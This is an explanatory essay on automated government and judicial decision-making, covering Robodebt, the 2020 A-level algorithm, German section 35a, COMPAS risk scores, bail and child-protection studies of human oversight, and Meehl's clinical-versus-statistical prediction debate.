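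Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, explains how to write such provisions in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). The note, which is not official policy, uses "automated decision making" broadly enough to include recommendations and summaries, but it requires express legislative authority only when the system itself makes an administrative decision. The bill must then nominate someone, usually a minister or agency head, to have ultimate responsibility, typically by treating the system's decision as that person's own.

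A deeming provision of this kind gives the claimant a decision to appeal against and someone to name in court, but it doesn't mean that anybody considered her case. The head of an agency could be deemed to have made 50,000 decisions overnight without having read any of the files.

Without such a provision, an authority that leaves a decision to software may break the common-law rule against unauthorised delegation. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the English Court of Appeal held that the suspension of several dockers was invalid because the local board had left discipline to the port manager. Civil servants may act for a minister without formal delegation under *Carltona* (1943), partly because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. This reasoning probably does not extend to software. An official who adopts every output without reading it also seems to be in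 a similar position to the board in *Barnard*.

### Robodebt

Even clear legal authority can't correct a bad calculation. Robodebt's software checked fortnightly income reports against yearly tax figures. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she earned nothing. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, someone earning A$1,000 should receive only A$200. The averaging therefore produces an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, although she owes nothing.

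The department sent out 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to disprove them, according to The Register's *Oz senate committee says 'robo-debt' program was 'set up to fail'* (2017). It had advised people to keep records for six months, yet it could raise debts going back years. The department denied that these notices were errors, because it had designed the system to ask recipients to respond. The Senate committee wanted humans to reassess every debt that had been calculated by averaging.

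That would have helped only if the reviewers could question the method. An employee who checked the woman's A$5,200 debt would have found the arithmetic correct. The employee would have needed payslips for each fortnight to discover the mistake, and permission to cancel the debt if nobody could find them.

In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaged income had not been enough to establish her debt. Naming an official as the legal author of the notice would not have changed this, because an average is poor evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A Royal Commission condemned the scheme in July 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

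### Rules that leave no room for the individual case

Robodebt gave wrong answers to a question that had only one correct answer. But when a statute says that an authority "may" do something, there is often more than one lawful answer, and courts require the authority to keep an open mind. An authority that applies a fixed rule to every case "fetters" its discretion and acts unlawfully. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords accepted that a ministry could have a policy of refusing grants for items costing less than £25, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A program can apply the £25 rule, but to comply with the law, the authority also needs a way to pass unusual arguments to a person who can depart from the rule.

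England's A-level grades in 2020 show how hard that can be on a large scale. Because of the pandemic, the government had cancelled the exams, which universities use to select students. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used a model that relied heavily on each school's past results, except in very small classes. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in chemistry, its best chemist in 2020 was unlikely to get one, even if her teacher had proposed it. The model lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. The government abandoned it on 17 August, four days after publishing the results.

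A student supported by Foxglove had threatened to sue, but no court ruled on the case. He could plausibly have argued that Ofqual had tied individual grades to other people's results. Ofqual could have answered that its job was to keep grades comparable from year to year, and that the grades teachers proposed were much more generous than past results. Ofqual denied that any automated decision-making had taken place, since teachers and exam boards were involved. But a teacher who ranked a pupil first couldn't determine which grade that rank would earn. Williams opens *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* with this controversy and argues that administrative law must become more nuanced to deal with such systems, including the scale on which they can repeat an error.

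An Australian case involves a clearer breach, because Parliament had expressly created a discretion and the software left it out. Jobseekers must complete tasks such as attending appointments, and can lose their benefits if they repeatedly fail to do so. Until April 2022, an official who found persistent failures without a reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment as the rules prescribed. Parliament then let officials choose whether to do this. The system went on cancelling payments as soon as officials recorded the failure. The officials did not consider whether to cancel them either, according to the Ombudsman's findings quoted by Information Age.

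The department stopped these cancellations in July 2024, after 964 people had lost their payments, and another 45 people then lost theirs under a related power. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the two agencies involved had acted contrary to law. Humans had taken part in these cases and may have assessed the excuses properly, but nobody had decided whether the person should lose the payment.

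The law can also exclude the official's discretion, as in Australia's home care system. Since November 2025, a professional assessor has interviewed each older person and entered the answers, and algorithms have then determined the funding level and priority. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that annual funding ranges from A$10,731 to A$78,106, and that an error of one level can change it by thousands of dollars. Under the regulations, the assessor can't replace the result, even if she thinks it is clinically inappropriate. The rule against fettering is little help here because it protects a discretion that the regulations don't give her.

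In October 2026, the Ombudsman called the department's implementation "unreasonable" and recommended that assessors be able to override the algorithm (Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*). His investigation did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). It therefore supports letting people correct obvious mistakes, but does not show whether assessors would set funding levels better overall. The government had announced an enhanced review route ten days before the report and has promised an independent review in 2027.

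### Australia's unfinished reforms

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted this recommendation. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). It was still working on the framework in 2026.

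In September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which she describes in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would require human oversight of high-risk government decisions, a power to override them, and a quick right to review. The government is unlikely to support it. Barlow reports in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* that another bill would instead let software exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements in the national disability insurance scheme.

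A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to explain in their privacy policies what types of significant decision their computer programs make and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision, so adding an official at the end doesn't necessarily avoid it. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on guidance in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). The duty might have helped journalists find Robodebt earlier, but the woman with the A$5,200 debt would not have learned from it how the department had calculated the amount.

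### Germany's exclusion of discretion

Germany sets a limit on automated decisions that the Australian disability bill would exceed. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate an administrative act, such as a permit or a demand for payment. A specific legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of appreciation is the authority's freedom to judge whether a vague condition is met, with only limited review by the courts. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, give broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as two of the few practical examples.

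German scholars have also discussed the problem that divided the judges in *Pintarich*, because an administrative act traditionally expresses the authority's intention. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer reply that German law already recognises some permits that arise when an authority misses a deadline, without anyone intending to grant them. Traffic lights also count as administrative acts. On this view, nobody has to form an intention in each case, because the legislature has authorised the procedure.

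Section 35a is only a rough guide to what software can do well. A statute may require a permit if there is a "prevailing public interest", a condition that courts can review in full. The authority then has no discretion or margin of appreciation, but a program would struggle to apply the test. In other cases, the statute gives the authority discretion but the facts leave only one lawful option, so automation may be permissible.

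The tax and social security codes are more flexible and allow automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. An official takes over a tax return if a risk system flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer asks for this in a dedicated field. Under the general act, an authority that uses automation must still consider relevant facts that someone has provided and the program would miss. Bavaria's 2022 law does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation, but it requires regular checks of the algorithms and a way to get advice and a hearing from a person.

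A breach of section 35a usually makes an act unlawful, not void, and a court may disregard it as a procedural error. If the software purported to exercise discretion, the flaw is more serious and the act may be void. But the section applies only to full automation. German law does little to restrict software that recommends a result to an official, although Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop exercising their discretion and accept the recommendation. The person affected would then have to show that the official who signed the decision had not really made it.

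### When a score is evidence

Judges have faced the same difficulty with risk scores in criminal sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis couldn't find out how the program weighed its factors, because its developer treated this as a trade secret.

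In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that a judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score must not be determinative, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain scores must also warn judges that the way COMPAS calculates them is a trade secret, that they rely on data about groups, and that studies suggest COMPAS may disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk.

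An appeal court can enforce part of this. It can check that the report contained the warnings and that the judge gave other reasons, then ask whether those reasons alone justify the sentence. But suppose an offence and a criminal record would justify anything from three to seven years, and a judge who has four years in mind sees a high score and imposes six. The appeal court would uphold the sentence because the other reasons justify six years, even though the score added two. In Loomis's case, the trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but neither he nor the appeal court could test this.

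The CJEU had better evidence in SCHUFA because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused people with low scores. A defendant could in principle produce similar evidence by comparing sentences for similar offenders with different scores. Researchers have measured such effects, but few defendants could obtain the data.

Canadian visa applicants have met a similar obstacle. The immigration department uses software called Chinook, which displays applicants' information in a spreadsheet so that officers can process applications faster. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man who was refused a work permit objected to its use. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, using input that the court described as assembled by artificial intelligence. It held that it would uphold or set aside the refusal depending on whether it was reasonable, whether or not the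 department had used such technology. A court can therefore overturn a refusal that ignores the applicant's evidence, but it can't help an applicant whose refusal is reasonable on paper, even if the officer would have read the file more carefully without the software.

Challenging a tool may be easier than proving that it influenced a decision. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered risk assessment tools used on Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner. The prison service had a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. The court held that the service had breached this duty by using the tools for years without checking whether they were valid for Indigenous people. Ewert did not have to prove that a score had changed any official's mind. However, he obtained only a declaration, and his constitutional claims failed.

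## How officials use scores and recommendations

Laws that rely on a human reviewer assume that she will follow a system's output when it is right and override it when it is wrong. But she may show automation bias, for example by paying a claim because its fraud score is only 12%, even though the file contains a forged payslip. She may instead distrust algorithms and ignore an accurate score. Anchoring occurs when the first number a person sees pulls her own estimate towards it. An official who would have put the risk at 40% after reading the file might say 25% if she saw the 12% score first. Officials may also follow advice selectively, for example by accepting high scores for foreign claimants and questioning them for everyone else.

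Correcting one of these behaviours can make another worse. For example, warning officials that the software makes mistakes might reduce automation bias but increase distrust. Anchoring can also help. If the true risk is 15%, anchoring that lowers an official's estimate from 40% to 25% makes it more accurate.

### Green's case against human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that these policies depend on an ability to oversee algorithms that most people don't have.

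The documents in the last group generally call for a reviewer who can disagree with the software, understands how it works and considers other information. Green finds evidence against relying on any of these three safeguards. People who are free to disagree tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations have sometimes made people trust wrong outputs more, as the EDPS also warned. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. For instance, police officers in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were.

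Green's second objection is that human oversight makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame for its errors to junior staff. Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that produced the system blamed its users, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to put the system into use.

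Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to justify doing so in a written report. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. For other uses, the agency would assess how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It could leave decisions that need little discretion largely to a trustworthy algorithm, but could not use an untrustworthy one for decisions that need a lot. In the remaining cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them. The agency would run experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners, and would plan how to monitor its staff afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's local model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments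 need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

Green's first objection conflates two comparisons. If officials do better with a model than without it, but worse than the model alone, their overrides have made the model's results worse, so they have failed as quality control. But the agency still makes fewer mistakes than it did without the model. Green accepts that advice can make people's predictions more accurate, and under his own proposal the agency could keep the model if it had evidence of this. His criticism therefore applies most strongly to policies that rely on officials to make an unreliable model safe.

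He also says that nobody yet knows to what extent better design could improve oversight. One promising method is to have reviewers reach a provisional decision before they see the output. Much of his evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers made predictions about strangers, with nothing at stake except a small payment. Real officials are harder to study, partly because their decisions determine what researchers can observe.

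### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. A judge releases 60 of them before trial, and 12 of the 60 (20%) fail to appear in court. An algorithm would have released all 100. To compare the two, researchers need to know how many of the 40 jailed defendants would have failed to appear if released, which they can't observe.

If the 40 jailed defendants were like the 60 released, another eight would have failed to appear, for a total of 20 out of 100. But the judge may have jailed them because of something the algorithm didn't take into account, such as a remark about leaving the state. If half of them would have failed to appear, the total is 32. The court's records are identical in both cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because only the defendants a judge releases get a label showing how they behaved. An evaluation that treats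 jailed and released defendants as alike ignores whatever else the judge knew, so it tends to favour the algorithm. Benefits agencies have a similar problem, since they mostly discover fraud in the claims they investigate.

Courts sometimes assign cases to judges more or less at random, which helps researchers estimate how many jailed defendants would have failed to appear if released. For example, a strict judge might release 60 out of 100 defendants, of whom 12 fail to appear, while a more lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 similar defendants, of whom 24 fail to appear. The 30 additional releases led to 12 additional failures, a rate of 40%. Researchers can use that rate as an estimate for 30 of the 40 defendants the stricter judge jailed. They still have to make an assumption about the other ten, because neither judge released defendants like them.

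*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an influential 2018 study of bail in which Kleinberg and colleagues used this method. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct, mainly failure to appear, and simulated what would happen if it made the release decisions. The model could reduce misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

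The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model only to imitate the judges, and it too did better than the judges, presumably because it had learned their general policy without their inconsistency from case to case.

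These results are about replacing judges, so they don't show what judges do when they receive a score. They also come from a more advanced model than most courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most deployed tools rely on older statistical methods. They could identify only one court or parole system that used advanced machine learning, Pennsylvania's parole board.

### Judges who depart from the recommendation

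Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations, and that its influence decreased over time. An offender's age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient than the tool recommended. Judges also gave black offenders longer sentences than the tool's advice would suggest. This may reflect racial bias, although judges might also have responded to facts missing from the data.

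Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the advice, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. This estimate assumes that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released offenders with the same score, so it is subject to the selective labels problem. It also can't show that the judges were mistaken, because a sentence may serve to punish or deter. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender for a serious crime may agree with the tool's prediction.

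In Kentucky, the form of the output affected judges' bail decisions, as did its content. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) explains that judges there could already see defendants' risk scores when, in June 2011, they began to receive recommendations for cases below a cut-off score. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could therefore compare cases with and without a recommendation, since judges had the same kind of prediction in both. Recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If judges had previously granted lenient bail in 50 of 100 such cases, they would now grant it in 65 to 70.

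The recommendation gave these judges little new information about risk. Albright's explanation is that it made mistakes less damaging to them. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can say that the official tool advised it. If that is right, a judge may follow a recommendation without trusting it, and teaching her more about the tool would make little difference. Green expects human oversight to shift responsibility from institutions to the people who operate the software, but in Kentucky the recommendation may have relieved judges of some of theirs.

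Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found a similar response to public pressure. Shortly before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon after the vote. The rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### Good and bad overrides

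*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests whether bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city improve on an algorithm's recommendations when they override them. From 2016 to early 2020, the judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Local law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so their decisions are easier to assess than sentencing decisions. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

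*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, an NBER paper, reports that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Since the algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, the judges were harsher than recommended in roughly 100 of every 1,000 cases and more lenient in roughly 86.

Defendants released by a lenient judge will commit more misconduct than those released by a strict one, even if the lenient judge is better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 out of 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct of those 80 with the likely misconduct of the 80 whom the algorithm ranked safest. A judge could then do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, not by being more lenient or strict.

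On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides led to an average of 24 more cases of misconduct for every 1,000 people released. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These figures depend heavily on the random assignment of cases. Without it, and with no other assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

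The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in demographics, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the factors it used. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't consider. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings that a defendant posed a threat. They also detained more low-risk people after handling an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances.

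Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on overrides would suit every judge. A court could improve accuracy by letting the best judges depart from the algorithm and restricting the rest. But identifying those judges would take years of data, and defendants might object that their judge's statistical record determined whether anyone could consider their circumstances. The study supports Green's claim that most people override badly. However, it compares judges who have the algorithm with the algorithm alone, so it doesn't show whether the algorithm made those judges' decisions better or worse.

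### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that compared bail decisions made with and without algorithmic recommendations. The trial covered 1,891 first hearings at which a judge either released someone on a signed promise to return or demanded cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment calculates risk scores from a defendant's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns them into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

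The judge made the same choice as the tool in 69.9% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% of cases after seeing it, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. The share of defendants who had to pay cash bail was almost the same in both groups, at 25.2% and 25.6%.

Randomisation also gets round part of the selective labels problem. The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then misses court, and demanding cash from someone who would have appeared without it. Nobody can count the second kind directly. But suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number, H, would appear if released on a promise. Without the tool, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 600 appear and 150 don't. She has wrongly demanded cash from H − 600 people, so her total number of mistakes is

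150 + (H − 600) = H − 450.

With the tool, she again releases 750, but 610 appear and 140 don't. Her mistakes are now

140 + (H − 610) = H − 470.

The tool has prevented 20 mistakes, whatever H is. Random assignment makes H about the same in both groups, so it cancels out. The method requires that the tool affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. This condition could fail if the judge told defendants their scores.

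In the actual data, the recommendations made no statistically significant difference to the judge's mistakes about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. But the analysis used interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and a single judge made all the decisions. If that judge was already as good as the best 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city, there was little room for the tool to improve the judge's decisions.

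Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have done alone. They could calculate only a range, because the judge had sometimes demanded cash from people whom the tool would have released. The tool was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. As with the fraud threshold, which of them is preferable depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. For violent crime, the judge was preferable if it was at least 0.35 times as bad. Below those ratios, they couldn't determine which was preferable.

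This result need not contradict the finding that the algorithm beat 90% of judges in the other city, because a tool can rank defendants well and still give poor advice if its threshold for recommending cash bail is too low. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants. The Dane County analysis tested the tool's actual recommendations, which depended on a threshold that someone had chosen. With that threshold, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%.

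The Dane County researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, the same information about each defendant and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its answers were harsher than the judge's and produced more unnecessary cash bail. The experiment tested one model with one prompt, and no judge reviewed the answers, so it doesn't show how a judge would use such a model or how a newer one would perform.

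### Child protection

Social workers who handle reports of child abuse have to decide within minutes which families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For half the families, chosen at random, the teams could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. A score of 15 corresponded to a 14% risk and a score of 20 to 48%.

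The software gave no recommendation, and the teams didn't have to use the score, though they consulted it in at least 73% of cases. The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and didn't include the new allegation. Trainers stressed this limit to the workers before the trial. A child with no history would get a low score even if a caller reported clear sexual abuse, which state law required the county to investigate.

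Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure the results, which partly avoids the selective labels problem because hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower, about 11% of the difference between children who went into foster care and those who didn't. The county investigated no more families than before, but the workers chose different ones, and didn't simply choose those with the highest scores.

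Notes from team meetings suggest that the score helped by summarising a family's history, which workers would otherwise have had to piece together from several databases. Workers then appear to have paid more attention to what had changed in the family and to the new allegation in light of that history. The improvement was greatest in complicated cases, including those where workers said they were unsure.

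The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the injury result suggests. The effect on the harm index was barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.046), and Grimon and Mills had specified the index's components in advance but not the combined index. Disparities in harm by race, sex and income roughly halved, but these changes weren't statistically significant. Workers with the tool investigated fewer low-risk Black children, a group they investigated unusually often without it. Only about 170 children in the sample, under 4%, were Black, so that result in particular needs repeating elsewhere.

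Even so, this is the best evidence against Green's broader claim, because professionals made better decisions about real families when they had a score and were free to disregard it. His own review includes an earlier exception from the same field, a 2020 report by De-Arteaga and colleagues that workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had overridden many of a similar tool's errors.

Several differences could explain why social workers gained more from a score than judges did. The Colorado workers had heard an allegation the model had not used, whereas the mid-Atlantic judges had little beyond a written report. The social workers also deliberated in groups and had to agree unanimously, so one member's reaction to a striking detail had less influence. They received a number without an instruction, so they had to decide what it meant for the family. Grimon and Mills point to the first two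 features. But the trial didn't randomly vary any of these features, so an agency that copied only one of them might not get the same results.

### Findings from experiments and from the field

Automation bias is well established in experiments, but there is less sign of it in courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk assessments, and in Virginia the tool's influence declined. The London police and the officials who processed Robodebt notices are more worrying examples. The difference may be because judges expect to exercise discretion, while the Robodebt staff had targets to meet. The Allegheny study is more informative than most about automation bias because it looked at erroneous scores.

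People sometimes distrust algorithmic advice, or at least ignore it, both in experiments and in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an experiment in which volunteers changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), advice made volunteers more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm. The high override rates in Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city fit this pattern, although some judges had good reasons to disagree.

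Evidence of anchoring on risk scores comes mainly from simulated decisions. Studies using fictional cases have found that judges are susceptible to anchoring in general. According to Green, experiments have also found that a risk score leads judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. In a real court, it would be difficult to distinguish this effect from a judge learning something useful from the score. Similarly, an official who sees a fraud score while reviewing a benefit claim might think more about fraud and less about hardship.

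Experiments and court data suggest that people use advice selectively by race. Green and Chen's volunteers responded to the same advice differently for black and white defendants, and the departures in Virginia were less favourable to black offenders. In a July 2023 version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2023) reported that recommendations of leniency widened the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants with identical scores. Albright attributed this to some judges following the recommendations more closely than others. If judges who mostly saw white defendants followed the advice more often, the gap could have widened without any judge treating the two groups differently. The Dane County trial found no significant effect on mistakes in either racial group.

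An official's decision may still depend on a sensitive characteristic, such as sex, even if the software leaves it out. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) asked volunteers to estimate people's results in a maths test using average scores for similar people. When the averages combined men and women, the volunteers on average expected men to do better, although women had done better. Separate averages for men and women corrected this mistaken belief, and the difference in the estimates disappeared. These were preliminary results from a laboratory task. A public agency that supplied separate risk scores for men and women might also have to defend them under discrimination law.

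Studies of whole court and probation systems suggest that risk assessments have modest benefits, but most of these studies are weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review of 22 studies by Viljoen and colleagues, in which risk assessment reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If half of defendants would otherwise have been incarcerated, that would lower the share to about 39%. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, often because they compared periods before and after a court adopted a tool, when other policies may also have changed.

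Experiments can also overstate how well people would predict at work. In a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as the COMPAS software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute this largely to the design, because the volunteers found out immediately after each prediction whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in later experiments without such feedback. Officials rarely get it, and when they do, it mostly concerns one kind of mistake. A judge may read in the newspaper about a dangerous person they released, but will never find out that someone they jailed was harmless.

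## When person and machine together are more accurate than either

A few of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on the algorithm's recommendations, but most did worse. Long before courts used algorithms, psychologists were asking when a person improves on a formula. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. He found about 20 studies that had tried both. In every one, the formula was at least as accurate as the person, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

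In one of these studies, from 1943, college counsellors and an equation each predicted first-year students' grades. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's school grades. The counsellors also had other test results, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

Grove and Meehl went on to review 136 studies, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the person in eight, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. A method counted as clearly more accurate if its lead was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the person had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more information than the person.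 The eight studies in which the person did better had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute those results to chance and the person's extra information. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a later review of Meehl's work, concludes that his finding has held up.

### The broken leg

When a formula and an expert predict social outcomes from the same evidence, the formula is at least as reliable as the expert, and usually more so. Bishop and Trout call this a "Golden Rule" in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*. But a person sometimes has evidence that the formula lacks. In Meehl's famous example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. The doctor should ignore the formula. Its designer could reasonably leave out broken legs because they are too rare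 to have made much difference to past cinema visits.

A benefits official is in the same position as the doctor if she finds a forged payslip in the file of a claimant with a 12% fraud score. But many facts that seem to justify overriding the model don't. If she overrides it in 100 cases because of something special about the claimant, and is right in 30 of them, she has corrected 30 errors and introduced 70.

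Some of Meehl's opponents thought every case was special. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport was right that this boy may differ from the others. But a probation officer who wants to use a figure other than 80% needs to know something about the boy that makes reoffending more or less likely, and his being unique isn't a reason to raise the figure or to lower it.

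Other critics said the dispute was unnecessary because the two methods complement each other. Grove and Meehl call this a "plausible-sounding" compromise that avoids the practical problem. Researchers can learn from both interviews and statistics, but someone making a prediction about one applicant must still choose a way to combine the facts. If the formula and the official disagree about whether a claim is fraudulent, the agency can't both pay it and refuse it. The benefit of having both therefore depends on how the agency settles their disagreements.

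### Counting who was right

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into a test for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a lesion. They record each case as three digits, for the person's unaided answer, the machine's answer and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a 101 case, the person was right, the machine was wrong and the final decision was right. In a 010 case, the machine was right but the final decision kept the person's wrong answer.

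If Pr(101) is the share of cases with the pattern 101, human correction means that

Pr(101) > Pr(010).

In other words, when the final decision sides with the person against the machine, the person is right more often than wrong. Algorithmic correction is the equivalent condition for decisions that side with the machine:

Pr(011) > Pr(100).

The connection with complementarity comes from subtracting one accuracy from another. The final decision is right in the patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the machine is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. The patterns 011 and 111 appear in both lists and cancel out, so

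team accuracy − machine accuracy = Pr(101) − Pr(010) + Pr(001) − Pr(110).

The same subtraction for the person, who is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111, gives

team accuracy − person's accuracy = Pr(011) − Pr(100) + Pr(001) − Pr(110).

On a yes-or-no question, the person and the machine give the same answer whenever both are right or both are wrong. The patterns 001 and 110 are therefore cases in which the final decision went against an answer they agreed on. If that never happens, both terms are zero, and the team is more accurate than the machine exactly when there is human correction, and more accurate than the person exactly when there is algorithmic correction (Theorem 1).

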